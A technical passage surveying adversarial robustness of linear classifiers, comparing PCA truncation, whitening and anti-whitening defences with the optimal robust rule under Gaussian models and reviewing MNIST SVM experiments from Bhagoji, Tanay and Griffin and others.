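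*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) compares two hypothetical classifiers whose weight vectors have the same length and put the same weight on the leading component. One spreads its remaining weight over the next few components, and the other spreads it over the components with the lowest variance. An attacker with a given budget can move both classifiers' scores equally far, but the second classifier's scores are typically closer to zero, so the attack flips more of its labels.

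However, equal influence is an assumption, and whether training produces it depends on λ. Two classical rules are at the ends of the range. Let m be the difference between the means of the two classes, and let mᵢ be its part along component i.

- *Fisher's linear discriminant* uses the weights C⁻¹m when there are more examples than features, so component i gets mᵢ/σᵢ².
- The *nearest-centroid classifier* assigns each input to the class with the closer mean. Its weight vector is m itself, so component i gets mᵢ.

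Suppose every component separates the class means by the same number of standard deviations, so mᵢ is proportional to σᵢ. Fisher's weights are then proportional to 1/σᵢ, as in Bhagoji and colleagues' argument, while the nearest-centroid weights are proportional to σᵢ.

A strongly regularised SVM behaves like the nearest-centroid classifier. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (Carmichael and Marron, 2017) proves that with n examples in each class, w points exactly along m once λ exceeds nD²/2, where D is the largest distance between two examples from different classes. Every example then falls inside the SVM's margin and has equal weight in w. The bias gets worse, though, and in one of the paper's examples the error rate jumps to around 50% even though the direction of w is good. If the classes differ in size, as they do when an SVM separates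 one digit from the other nine, w points only approximately along m.

The same theorem applies to transformed data, where the difference between the class means is Bm. So u points along Bm, and the effective weights Bᵀu point along BᵀBm = Cᶜm. Whitening turns the strongly regularised SVM into Fisher's discriminant, while anti-whitening moves it past the nearest-centroid classifier, away from Fisher's discriminant. The table shows the results for two components with variances 1 and 0.01 and m = (1, 0.1). The last column is the average ℓ2 distance from the inputs to the boundary, counting the distance as negative for misclassified inputs. For two classes of equal size, this average is half of m·w/‖w‖.

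| Transformation before a strongly regularised SVM | Effective weights, up to scale | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Whitening | (1, 10) | 0.10 |
| None | (1, 0.1) | 0.50 |
| Anti-whitening, c = 1 | (1, 0.001) | 0.50 |
| PCA truncation, k = 1 | (1, 0) | 0.50 |

Whitening brings the boundary five times closer to the inputs. Anti-whitening and truncation don't move it farther away here, because the nearest-centroid classifier already has the largest average distance between inputs and boundary of any linear classifier. Those two transformations help most when λ is small and the SVM would otherwise rely heavily on low-variance components. The second component is also useful for classification in this example. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, the whitened classifier gets 84% of clean inputs right and the other three get 72%.

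### Dropping by low variance and dropping by high weight

The defence removes components with low variance on the grounds that they have high weights. The two criteria select the same components when the weights fall steadily as the variance rises, which happens if the components are about equally useful and the penalty is weak.

On MNIST, truncation removes components in a different order than a defender would who dropped the largest weights first, and the two orders differ at both ends of the ranking. The first component has the largest weight, so dropping by weight would start with the most useful component. The components that come from blank border pixels have no variance, and an SVM gives them a weight of zero because any weight there would add to the penalty without reducing the loss. Truncation removes these components first, which leaves the classifier unchanged.

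What matters for the average distance is how large a component's weight is relative to the difference between the class means. Take every mᵢ as positive, which only requires choosing the sign of each component. Slightly lowering the weight on component i then increases the average distance exactly when

aᵢ/mᵢ > (a₁² + … + a_d²) / (a₁m₁ + … + a_d m_d).

For the whitened classifier in the table, the right-hand side is 101/2, or 50.5. The ratio aᵢ/mᵢ is 1 for the first component and 100 for the second, so only the second has too much weight. By the same test, the first principal component of MNIST is worth keeping because its large weight matches a large difference between the class means.

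For Fisher's discriminant, aᵢ/mᵢ equals 1/σᵢ², so the components with the highest ratios are those with the lowest variance. For other classifiers, variance is a proxy for the ratio. It is practical because the defender can compute it before training and without labels, whereas the weights depend on λ and change whenever the classifier is retrained.

### Tilting the boundary without changing the labels

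Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, describe the same weakness geometrically. They argue that a classifier is easy to evade when its boundary lies close to the data, and that it can do so while still separating the classes well. Their measure is the *deviation angle* δ between the classifier's weight vector w and the nearest-centroid direction m. In a follow-up article, Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, show that for two classes of equal size

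average distance to the boundary = ½‖m‖ cos δ.

The distance is greatest at 0 degrees. It falls to half its maximum at 60 degrees and to less than 2% of it at 89 degrees.

Rotating w towards a direction z that is perpendicular to m, and along which the data hardly vary, moves the boundary closer to the data. Tanay and Griffin asked how many inputs would change labels. If the data form a round, bell-shaped cloud centred on the boundary, the old and new boundaries cross in the middle of the cloud, and only inputs in two opposite wedges between them change labels. The share of labels that change is therefore the angle of rotation divided by 180 degrees.

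For a flattened cloud, they first stretch z until the cloud is round, which changes the angles. Let r be the standard deviation along z divided by the standard deviation along the part of w that is perpendicular to z. If the rotation takes w from an angle α towards z to an angle β, the share of labels that change is

(1/π) [arctan(r tan β) − arctan(r tan α)], with angles in radians.

In their example, w goes from 10% to 90% of a right angle, or from 9 to 81 degrees, along a direction with variance 10⁻⁶, while the variance in the other direction is 1. Only 0.2% of the labels change. The average distance to the boundary, meanwhile, falls by a factor of cos 9°/cos 81°, or 6.3. Applying their formula to the same rotation at other variances shows how flat the direction has to be:

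| Variance along z | Labels that change | Reduction in average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 6.3 times |
| 0.01 | 17% | 6.3 times |
| 0.0001 | 2.0% | 6.3 times |
| 0.000001 | 0.2% | 6.3 times |

Accuracy on clean data is therefore almost no help in detecting a tilt along a very flat direction, and no help if the variance in that direction is zero. In *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018) trained a logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, then tilted it by adding k times the last principal component to its weight vector, for five values of k from 0 to 100. All five classifiers had a test error of 2.0%, but the change needed to evade them shrank as k grew, because ‖w‖ increased while the scores on clean images stayed the same.

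An ordinary SVM would not make that change, because the extra weight would raise the penalty without reducing the loss. But it may tilt along a direction with a little variance if this lets it fit a few difficult training examples. Tanay and Griffin give an example with artificial images of 100 × 100 pixels. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on these images ignores the left half, so an attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the boundary. The resulting image also looks halfway between the classes to a person.

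They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, so that no classifier could have an expected error below 2.5%. A regularised SVM was mostly unaffected by the corrupted images, and its deviation angle was about 3 degrees. An unregularised SVM classified every training image correctly, including the noise, but its deviation angle was about 87 degrees and barely visible changes could evade it.

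### Adversarial examples that buy accuracy and those that buy nothing

The nearest-centroid classifier is the hardest to evade by this measure, but it is rarely the most accurate. Tanay and Griffin therefore ask whether a larger deviation angle improves accuracy. They take the linear classifier with the smallest deviation angle among those with the lowest achievable error rate, and use its angle to divide adversarial examples into three types.

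- Type 0 affects even the nearest-centroid classifier.
- Type 1 affects classifiers with deviation angles up to that of the most accurate classifier. Along the best available path between the two, each increase in the angle brings a lower error rate.
- Type 2 affects classifiers with larger angles. These classifiers are needlessly vulnerable, because another linear classifier is at least as accurate and has a smaller deviation angle.

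This division implies that a defence can remove type 2 examples without reducing clean accuracy, but that removing type 1 examples reduces it. PCA truncation reduces accuracy only slightly as long as the discarded components only help the classifier to fit noise. Accuracy falls once k is so small that truncation discards components the most accurate classifier needs, and the defender needs labelled data to find that value of k.

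The types are less distinct in practice than in theory. Nobody knows the lowest achievable error rate for real data, so it has to be estimated from a test set. The deviation angle also describes only an average ℓ2 distance. A classifier with a larger average can still have more inputs close to its boundary, which lowers its robust accuracy at small budgets. The angle is even less informative under ℓ∞, because the dual norm depends on how w is spread over the pixels.

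Ordinary regularisation can also prevent type 2 examples, as it did with the artificial images, provided that the penalty applies to weights on the original pixels. Tanay and Griffin found that whitening MNIST before training pushed the deviation angle to almost exactly 90 degrees, even though they had chosen the regularisation strength that gave the best accuracy. Whitening multiplies the penalty on squared weight along each component by that component's variance, so weight along the directions with the least variance is barely penalised.

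## The most robust linear rule and its cost in accuracy

Calculating robust accuracy, rather than just an average distance to the boundary, requires a model of how the inputs are distributed. The usual choice is to model each of the two classes as a Gaussian, which gives an exact robust accuracy for every linear classifier and a formula for the most robust one. Truncation and anti-whitening can be compared with that optimum.

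### Two Gaussian classes

In this model, half of the inputs have the label y = +1 and half have y = −1. The positive inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and the negative inputs follow a Gaussian with mean −μ and the same covariance. By symmetry, the best boundary passes through the origin, so the bias is zero.

The product y(w·x) is positive when the classifier is right. A weighted sum of Gaussian features is itself Gaussian, so this product has mean w·μ and variance wᵀΣw. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can lower it by at most ε‖w‖. The classifier withstands the attack if the product is larger than that, which happens with probability

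robust accuracy = Φ( (w·μ − ε‖w‖) / √(wᵀΣw) ).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, so Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 97.7%. Setting ε = 0 gives the clean accuracy. For other norms, the dual norm replaces ‖w‖. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) gives the general form.

### The best rule under ℓ2

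Maximising the formula over w gives

w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ solves τ‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ‖ = ε.

The equation for τ has exactly one solution as long as ε is smaller than ‖μ‖, and τ grows with ε. If the axes are the principal directions of Σ, with variances σᵢ², each weight is simply

wᵢ = μᵢ / (σᵢ² + τ).

With no attacker, τ is 0 and the most robust rule is Fisher's linear discriminant. As the attacker's budget ε approaches ‖μ‖, τ grows without limit and the weights become proportional to μ, which gives the nearest-centroid classifier. The budget therefore determines where the most robust rule lies between these two classical rules. Once ε reaches ‖μ‖, the attacker can move both class means to the origin, and no classifier does better than guessing.

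Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives a compact proof that no classifier of any type beats this one, and credits earlier papers with the result. Suppose the attacker adds −yτw to every input, which is within the budget because τ‖w‖ = ε. This moves the class means from ±μ to ±(μ − τw), which equal ±Σw because (Σ + τI)w = μ. The attacked data are still two Gaussian classes with covariance Σ, so the most accurate classifier for them is Fisher's, with weights Σ⁻¹Σw = w. Any other classifier makes at least as many errors as w against this fixed attack, and the best attack on that classifier causes at least as many errors as the fixed one. The rule w makes no more errors against the best attack than against the fixed one, so it is optimal.

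Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, three of the four inventors of the PCA defence, proved a more general version of the result two years later in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019). Their version allows any attack budget whose shape is convex and symmetric. This covers ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ but not ℓ0, which needs a different kind of classifier. The attacker again shifts the two means towards each other, choosing the shift z that makes them hardest to tell apart, and the optimal weights are Σ⁻¹(μ − z). Dan and colleagues restate the theorem in this form, but they give the rule for ε = 0 as the sign of μ·x, which is correct only when Σ is a multiple of the identity. Their general formula gives the weights at ε = 0 as Σ⁻¹μ.

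The result that linear rules are optimal assumes Gaussian data. For other data, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal derive a lower bound on the error of any classifier by pairing inputs from different classes. If a 3 and a 7 are less than 2ε apart, an attacker with budget ε can turn both into the image halfway between them, so any classifier gets at least one of the two wrong. They computed this bound for 2,000 MNIST images of each digit under ℓ2 and compared it with the error of a neural network trained on attacked images. The network's error exceeded the bound by a margin that grew with the budget, and training no longer converged for budgets above 3.8.

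### How the defences compare with the optimum

None of these papers compares the optimum with the PCA defences, but the comparison takes only a short calculation. Take a linear classifier fitted by least squares to the labels +1 and −1, with enough examples for sampling error to be negligible. Without a penalty, its weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ. Anti-whitening with strength c is equivalent to a penalty of λwᵀΣ⁻ᶜw, and the weights become proportional to

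(Σ + λΣ⁻ᶜ)⁻¹μ, or μᵢ / (σᵢ² + λσᵢ^(−2c)) for each component.

- With c = 0, the ordinary penalty on squared weights, this has exactly the form of the optimum, and λ = τ gives the most robust classifier there is.
- With c = −1, which is whitening, the weights are μᵢ / ((1 + λ)σᵢ²). The factor 1 + λ doesn't affect the boundary, so the result is Fisher's discriminant however large λ is, and the penalty gives no protection.
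- With c above 0, the penalty grows as the variance falls, whereas the optimum adds the same τ to every variance. The classifier therefore gives low-variance components too little weight relative to the rest once λ is large.
- Truncation sets the discarded weights to zero. The optimal weight is zero only where the class means don't differ at all.

The calculation uses the covariance within each class. PCA on unlabelled data uses the pooled covariance Σ + μμᵀ, which also includes the difference between the classes. This changes nothing for c = 0 and usually little when the classes differ only slightly, but it can rotate the principal components.

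The result for c = 0 also holds for SVMs. With unlimited Gaussian data, the average hinge loss depends on w only through w·μ and wᵀΣw. Setting the derivative of the loss plus the ordinary penalty to zero again gives weights proportional to (Σ + tI)⁻¹μ, and t takes every positive value as the SVM's λ varies. In this model, an untransformed SVM with the right λ is therefore the most robust classifier possible against ℓ2 attacks, and a linear transformation can help only if λ was chosen badly.

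### Four rules on one example

Suppose μ = (2, 0.2), the standard deviations are 1 and 0.1, and the budget is ε = 0.5. Both features separate the class means by the same number of standard deviations. Fisher's weights are (2, 20), the same as in the earlier worked example, and the input from that example is the mean of the positive class.

| Rule | Weights, up to scale | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
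|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (Fisher) | (1, 10) | 99.8% | 23.4% |
| Second feature dropped | (1, 0) | 97.7% | 93.3% |
| Anti-whitening, c = 1, λ = 0.01 | (1, 0.1) | 97.8% | 93.5% |
| Optimum, τ ≈ 0.30 | (1, 0.42) | 98.1% | 93.8% |

For the standard rule, w·μ is 8, ‖w‖ is 20.1 and √(wᵀΣw) is 2.83. Its clean accuracy is Φ(8/2.83) and its robust accuracy is Φ((8 − 10.05)/2.83). The average positive input is 0.398 from the boundary, less than the budget, so the attack succeeds on most inputs.

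The second feature is worth so little under attack because the attacker's best shift removes nearly all of the class difference along it. The shift removes a fraction τ/(σᵢ² + τ) of the difference along each feature, which is 23% for the first and 97% for the second. This leaves means of 1.54 and 0.006, so the second mean is only a sixteenth of a standard deviation from zero.

Both defences get within half a percentage point of the optimum, which looks impressive next to 23.4%. But ordinary regularisation does just as well over a wide range of strengths:

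| λ, with no transformation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | 23.4% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 65.1% |
| 0.1 | 98.6% | 93.1% |
| 0.30 | 98.1% | 93.8% |
| 1 | 97.9% | 93.7% |
| very large | 97.8% | 93.5% |

A defender who chose λ for the best clean accuracy would choose 0, the least robust setting. Dropping the second feature raises robust accuracy by 70 points compared with the classifier at λ = 0, but lowers robust accuracy by half a point and clean accuracy by 0.4 points compared with the classifier at λ = 0.30. A fair test therefore chooses λ separately for each transformation.

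The example makes anti-whitening look slightly better than it usually is. With two features, only the ratio of the weights matters, so anti-whitening with c = 1 can also reach the optimum, at a λ of about 0.0023. With more features it generally can't. If we add a third feature with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.3, and use the best λ for each method, the optimum has a robust accuracy of 97.0%, compared with 96.7% for anti-whitening with c = 1 and 96.6% for dropping the lowest-variance feature. Penalising low-variance features too heavily lowers robust accuracy only slightly here, because the attacker can erase most of their signal anyway.

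Pooling the classes makes little difference either. The top principal component of the pooled data is tilted about 4.6 degrees from the first feature, and truncating to that component gives 97.8% clean and 93.5% robust accuracy.

### When the class signal has low variance

Truncation does well in this example because the first feature has both the larger variance and the larger difference between the class means. Now suppose that μ = (0, 1.5) and the standard deviations are 3 and 0.5. The first feature is useless because it has the same distribution in both classes, but PCA ranks it first because its variance is 9. The second feature has a pooled variance of 2.5, of which 2.25 comes from the difference between the classes.

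Truncation to k = 1 keeps that feature and leaves an accuracy of 50%, with or without an attack. The discarded feature alone would give a clean accuracy of Φ(1.5/0.5), or 99.9%, and a robust accuracy of Φ((1.5 − 0.5)/0.5), or 97.7%. A defender with labelled data would notice the failure at once from the clean accuracy. A milder failure is harder to spot, because the transformation may remove only part of the signal and the drop can look like the accuracy normally lost in making a classifier robust.

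Low variance indicates vulnerability only if the class means are also close together. Whether an ℓ2 attacker can erase the difference between the means depends on their distance in the original units, regardless of the variance. Here that distance is 1.5, three times the attacker's budget.

Anti-whitening handles this case in theory, because the weight on the first feature is μ₁ divided by a positive number, and μ₁ is zero. In practice the defender has to estimate μ, and with 100 training examples the typical error in μ₁ is 3/√100 = 0.3. Suppose the estimate is (0.3, 1.5), the covariance is known exactly, and λ is very large. An untransformed classifier then has weights proportional to (0.3, 1.5) and classifies 97% of clean inputs correctly. Anti-whitening with c = 1 multiplies those weights by the pooled variances, giving (2.7, 3.75), and clean accuracy falls to 75%.

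### What robustness costs on clean inputs

In the four-rule example, the optimum lowers clean accuracy by 1.7 points and raises robust accuracy by 70 points. The loss is small compared with the gain, but the clean error rate rises eightfold, from 0.23% to 1.87%, which could matter to someone who filters millions of harmless messages.

The most robust rule sometimes loses no accuracy. Under ℓ2 with balanced classes, it is the same as the standard rule if the class means differ only along directions with the same variance, because adding τ to equal variances rescales all the weights by the same factor. More generally, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal show that one classifier is optimal for every budget if the attacker's norm has the same shape as the data distribution, so a trade-off arises only when the two shapes differ.

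An ℓ∞ attacker creates such a mismatch even when every feature has variance 1 and all features are independent. The attacker's best shift then changes each mean by ε, or to zero if it is smaller than that, and the optimal weights are

wᵢ = sign(μᵢ) · max(|μᵢ| − ε, 0).

Like truncation, this rule drops features entirely, but it drops the ones on which the classes differ least rather than the ones with the least variance. All the variances here are equal, so PCA could not rank the features.

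Dan and colleagues give an example of two problems that are equally easy without an attacker but differ greatly in the best robust accuracy. Both have 784 independent features of variance 1. In the first, every feature has a class mean of 6/28, or 0.214. In the second, one feature has a class mean of 6 and all the others have a class mean of 0. Clean accuracy is nearly perfect in both. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.214, the attacker can erase the whole class difference in the first problem, so no classifier can do better than 50%. In the second, the attacker can only reduce the mean from 6 to 5.79, and the best robust accuracy is still almost 100%.

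Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, calculated how much clean accuracy the most robust ℓ∞ rule loses when the classes are balanced. For small budgets ε, the loss is at most proportional to ε². The loss also shrinks exponentially as the classes move apart. They conclude that much of the accuracy loss in practical robust training is not inherent in the data. For uncorrelated features, the loss disappears only if every feature that separates the classes does so by the same amount, which they consider implausible in real data.

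Unequal class sizes create a trade-off even where balanced classes have none. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, study classes with covariance I under ℓ2 when a share π of the inputs is positive. The optimal rule predicts the positive class when

(1 − ε/‖μ‖) μ·x > ½ ln((1 − π)/π).

With π = ½ the right-hand side is zero, so the factor on the left has no effect and the budget does not change the boundary. When one class is rarer, the attack in effect shrinks the evidence in x but not the difference in class sizes, so the boundary moves towards the rare class.

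One of their illustrations has ‖μ‖ = 1, π = 0.2 and ε = 0.5. Applying their formulas to it gives these accuracies:

| Rule | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy on the rare class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 88.8% | 79.2% | 62% |
| Most robust | 86.3% | 81.4% | 35% |
| Always predict the common class | 80% | 80% | 0% |

Without an attack, the most robust rule is 2.5 points less accurate overall than the most accurate rule, and the entire loss is on the rare class. It misses nearly two-thirds of the rare inputs, so if the rare class were malware, a defender would hardly consider it the better detector. The table also shows that, under attack, the most accurate rule does slightly worse than always predicting the common class.

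Dobriban and colleagues prove that using a non-linear classifier does not avoid this trade-off, because for any classifier there is a linear one with clean and robust accuracy at least as high. The proof uses the fact that, among all regions with a given probability under a Gaussian distribution, one with a flat boundary gains the least probability when it grows by ε in every direction. Attacks enlarge the region of errors in this way. They also show that, for data with a single feature, classifiers close to the best robust accuracy must be close to linear.

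Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues also found that a slight class imbalance can increase the clean error of the most robust rule. Without an attacker, imbalance makes the task easier because the classifier can favor the larger class. In their model, the increase occurs when the features are uncorrelated, all separate the classes equally, and the attacker's budget is more than half of each feature's mean.

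With three classes, the most robust rule may never predict one of them. Dobriban and colleagues give an example with three Gaussian classes in a row, containing 35%, 30% and 35% of the inputs. The most accurate rule assigns an interval to the middle class, but a rule that never predicts that class is more robust. If the interval is narrower than 2ε, an attacker can push every input out of it, so the interval causes errors on the outer classes without protecting any input from the middle one. A tiny change in the class sizes can make the most robust rule switch from predicting the middle class to never predicting it.

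### Adversarial training of a linear classifier

*Adversarial training* means fitting a classifier to inputs that have already undergone the worst change within the budget. For neural networks, this requires a new search for attacks at every training step, which a linear classifier doesn't need. The attack reduces each product yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) by ε times the dual norm of w, and the SVM's total loss becomes

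Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + ε‖w‖),

with the dual norm in place of ‖w‖ when the attacker uses a norm other than ℓ2. If ε‖w‖ = 1, for example, a training input with a product of 3 still costs nothing, while one with a product of 0.4 costs 1.6 instead of 0.6.

This closely resembles regularisation. Every example that already had a positive loss adds an extra ε‖w‖, which penalises large weights, but examples far on the correct side of the boundary add nothing. The two are exactly equivalent if the attacker has one budget to divide among all the training examples and no linear classifier separates them perfectly. The worst attack then uses the entire budget on a single misclassified example, and the total loss rises by the budget times ‖w‖. Dobriban and colleagues credit a 2009 paper by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor with showing that certain robust SVMs are equivalent to regularised ones.

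Penalising ‖w‖ produces the same set of classifiers as penalising ‖w‖² when the strength of each penalty varies, so under ℓ2 penalising ‖w‖ is equivalent to ordinary regularisation. Under ℓ∞ the matching penalty is the sum of the absolute weights. Unlike the penalties implied by whitening and anti-whitening, these do not depend on the variance of the data.

For the two Gaussian classes, adversarial training with unlimited data finds the optimal rule, because setting the derivative of the adversarial loss to zero gives the same equation for the direction of w as maximising robust accuracy. It is therefore a strong baseline for any transformation. The defender chooses only the budget, which determines the amount of regularisation, so no separate λ is needed. Adversarial training takes about as long as training an ordinary SVM and works for every norm with a dual.

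It doesn't make a classifier robust to everything, though. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) used Gaussian data with a core feature that always matches the label and a spurious feature that usually does, such as the background in the bird pictures. They trained one linear classifier, used it to attack the training data, and trained a second classifier on the result. When the attack had a large ℓ∞ budget, the second classifier relied more on the spurious feature if that feature's two values were more clearly separated than the core feature's, and less if they were less clearly separated.

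### Few examples and many features

The results so far assume that the defender knows μ and Σ or has unlimited data. Dan and colleagues study a defender who estimates both from n examples with d features and puts the estimates into the formula for the optimal rule. The resulting classifier's robust error exceeds the minimum by an amount proportional to d/n. They also prove that no other method can improve substantially on that rate, even when the attacker's norm is not ℓ2. The excess error also contains a factor that shrinks exponentially as the classes' separation after the attack grows, so it is smallest on problems where robust classification is easy.

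In simulations with 50 features, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 and between 50 and 12,800 training examples, the method's extra error kept falling as the training set grew. The nearest-centroid classifier's extra error instead levelled off above zero, because that classifier converges to the wrong direction for an ℓ∞ attacker.

The d/n rate suggests that truncation could help when examples are scarce, because a classifier with k components has fewer quantities to estimate than one with all d. Calculations that assume unlimited data leave out this advantage. Ordinary regularisation also reduces sampling error, however, so preferring truncation for this reason would require a direct comparison of the two.

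More data does not make standard training robust. Kumano shows this with linear transformers, simplified versions of the networks behind language models. Such a network takes labelled examples as input and uses a linear classifier to label a new example, without changing its own parameters. Kumano trained some networks on clean inputs and others on attacked inputs, then tested them on new tasks with 100 features, ten of which distinguished the classes. The attacks had an ℓ2 budget of 0.8 and were optimal because the classifiers were linear.

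| Labelled examples | Standard: clean | Standard: robust | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.6% | 63.5% | 84.8% | 67.8% |
| 100 | 98.0% | 45.1% | 93.6% | 76.6% |
| 1,000 | 98.4% | 45.1% | 94.0% | 77.6% |

With more examples, the standard networks became more accurate but less robust, probably because their weights came closer to Fisher's rule, which puts heavy weight on low-variance features. The robustness figures for standard training at 100 and 1,000 examples varied by 13 to 16 points from run to run, so only the broad pattern is reliable. Kumano proves that the gap between standard training and the optimum persists even with infinite data if the classes differ along directions with different variances.

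All of these results count an attack as successful whenever the classifier's label no longer matches the original one. But a large enough edit may turn the input into something that really does look like the other class. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* separates the two cases by assuming a true linear score w*·x and calling an attack *consistent* if it leaves that score unchanged. The attacker can then move only at right angles to w*. For an ℓ2 budget, a consistent attack on x exists exactly when

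ε‖w⊥‖ ≥ |w·x|,

where w⊥ is the part of the classifier's weight vector that is perpendicular to w*. A classifier that points exactly along w* can't be fooled in this way, whatever its weights.

No method reaches that alignment from a finite sample in the paper's main model, so some consistent attacks always remain. The best possible method's shortfall shrinks in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of features and n is the sample size. In both theory and simulations, the error from consistent attacks falls faster with more data than the usual robust error does. These attacks can be small. For inputs of length about 1, a consistent ℓ2 attack of size roughly 1/√d (0.036 for 784 features) flips half of the labels.

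The same paper analyses how adding features affects robustness when labels depend on a limited number of hidden variables, which the classifier observes only through noisy features. Extra features can improve overall robustness but leave some inputs more exposed to consistent attacks, and the trend may reverse when there are far more features than hidden variables.

Counting only consistent attacks reverses the ranking in the four-rule example. The true score, which determines how likely each class is given x, has Fisher's weights (2, 20) in this example. The standard rule matches this score exactly, so every successful attack on it moves the input to a point where the other class is more common on clean data. None of these attacks is consistent, although the rule's ordinary robust accuracy is 23.4%. Against the most robust rule, consistent attacks within the budget of 0.5 succeed on about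 3.5% of inputs.

The right measure depends on what determines the true label. If the label depends only on what the input looks like, a classifier is not wrong to label a 7 as a 9 after an edit has made it look like one. Spam is still spam after the sender rewords it to resemble ordinary mail, so ordinary robust accuracy is the right measure for a spam filter.

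## Experiments on linear support vector machines

In the Gaussian model, transforming the features doesn't help a linear SVM that has the right penalty. Real data aren't Gaussian, and nobody knows the right penalty in advance, so only experiments can show whether transformations help in practice. The main measurements on linear SVMs date from 2016 and 2017 and use two small datasets, MNIST and the smartphone activity records. Bhagoji and colleagues tested truncation on both. Tanay and Griffin used MNIST to test whitening and several strengths of regularisation.

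### An early version of the defence

Two of the inventors, Bhagoji and Mittal, presented the idea at a seminar before the paper appeared. Their *Dimensionality reduction as a defense against evasion attacks on machine learning classifiers* (2016) described two ways to use PCA. In retraining, the defender trains a new SVM on the top k components, as in the later paper. In reconstruction, the defender keeps the old SVM and removes everything outside the top k components from each input before classifying it.

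For a linear classifier, reconstruction is equivalent to setting the discarded components of the weight vector w to zero. If P is the matrix that deletes those components, then w·(Px) = (Pw)·x, so the defended classifier has effective weights Pw. If the kept components account for 10% of the squared length of w, an uninformed attacker, who still moves along w, shifts the score by only 10% as much as before. An informed attacker moves along Pw and shifts it by √0.1, or 32%, as much. The informed attacker therefore needs a perturbation only about a third as large as the uninformed attacker's to shift the score by the same amount.

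On MNIST, the attack made the undefended SVM misclassify 92.33% of the digits, compared with 9.43% with retraining and 10.39% with reconstruction. A truncated SVM misclassifies roughly 9% of untouched digits, so the attack probably caused hardly any extra errors against the defended SVMs. On the activity data, reconstruction lowered the misclassification rate from 77.88% to 28.74%. The attacker in these tests did not know about the defence, and Bhagoji and Mittal listed attackers who do as ongoing work.

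The attack was also weaker than the optimal one. To disguise a 7, it subtracted a multiple of w₇, the weight vector for that class, but the shortest path to another class runs along a difference such as w₇ − w₉. According to one slide, a budget of 2.0 was enough to fool the undefended SVM on the whole test set. The optimal attack in the later paper succeeded on 99% of the test set with a budget of 0.5.

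A hard-margin SVM maximises the margin, which is the distance from its boundary to the closest training example. Removing components can shrink the largest possible margin but never widen it, because every boundary available after truncation was also available before, at the same distance from every example. Bhagoji and Mittal's explanation for retraining, that an SVM's margin grows when there are fewer dimensions, is therefore wrong for hard-margin SVMs.

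However, the average distance can grow. Take two positive examples at (2, 0.2) and (0.05, 0.2), and two negative ones at (−2, −0.2) and (−0.05, −0.2). A hard-margin SVM gives these results with both features and with the first alone:

| Features used | Distance to the closest example | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| First only | 0.05 | 1.03 |

With both features, the SVM tilts its boundary to maximise its distance from the two examples near the middle, which brings it closer to the other two. The same thing happened to the unregularised SVM that Tanay and Griffin trained on artificial images with 5% noise. Truncation can make a typical input harder to attack by preventing this tilt, even though it narrows the margin.

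### Truncation on handwritten digits

In their 2017 experiments, Bhagoji and colleagues tested retraining against both kinds of attacker. They trained one linear SVM on the full MNIST images and others on the top k principal components, then attacked each with perturbations of increasing ℓ2 norm.

At k = 80, about a tenth of the 784 components remain. An informed attacker with a budget of 0.5 succeeded 99.04% of the time against the undefended SVM and 19.75% against the truncated one. The budget needed to fool the classifier on half the test set rose from 0.16 to 0.95, a factor of 5.9.

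Converting success rates into robust accuracy requires knowing which inputs they include. With a budget of 1.0, the uninformed attacker's success rate fell from 100% to 3.4%, well below the share of unmodified digits that a truncated SVM misclassifies. The success rate must therefore exclude most inputs that were misclassified before the attack. If it is calculated only over digits that were classified correctly before the attack, robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5 rose from 0.9% to 73%.

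That is a large gain, but the defended classifier is still fragile. An ℓ2 change of 0.95, spread evenly over an image, alters each pixel by 0.034, or about 9 of the 255 steps between black and white. For the undefended SVM, the figure is 1.5 steps. The optimal attack doesn't spread its changes evenly, so these figures only indicate scale. Still, a change of this size leaves a digit easy to read and fools the truncated SVM about half of the time.

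The informed attacker also succeeds far more often than the uninformed one. At k = 80, an informed attacker with a budget of 0.95 fools the classifier on half of the test set, while an uninformed attacker with a slightly larger budget succeeds on 3.4% of inputs.

Clean accuracy falls slowly at first as the defender drops components:

| Components kept | Clean accuracy | Errors per 10,000 digits |
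|---|---|---|
| All 784 | 91.52% | 848 |
| 80 | 90.64% | 936 |
| 40 | 89.03% | 1,097 |

Dropping the 704 components with the lowest variance adds 88 errors, and dropping another 40 adds 161. Truncation improves robustness with little loss of accuracy until k is somewhere between 80 and 60. Below that point, each gain in robustness comes with a larger loss of accuracy. This point depends on the data, so a defender with a different dataset has to find it by training at several values of k.

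### A smaller gain on the activity data

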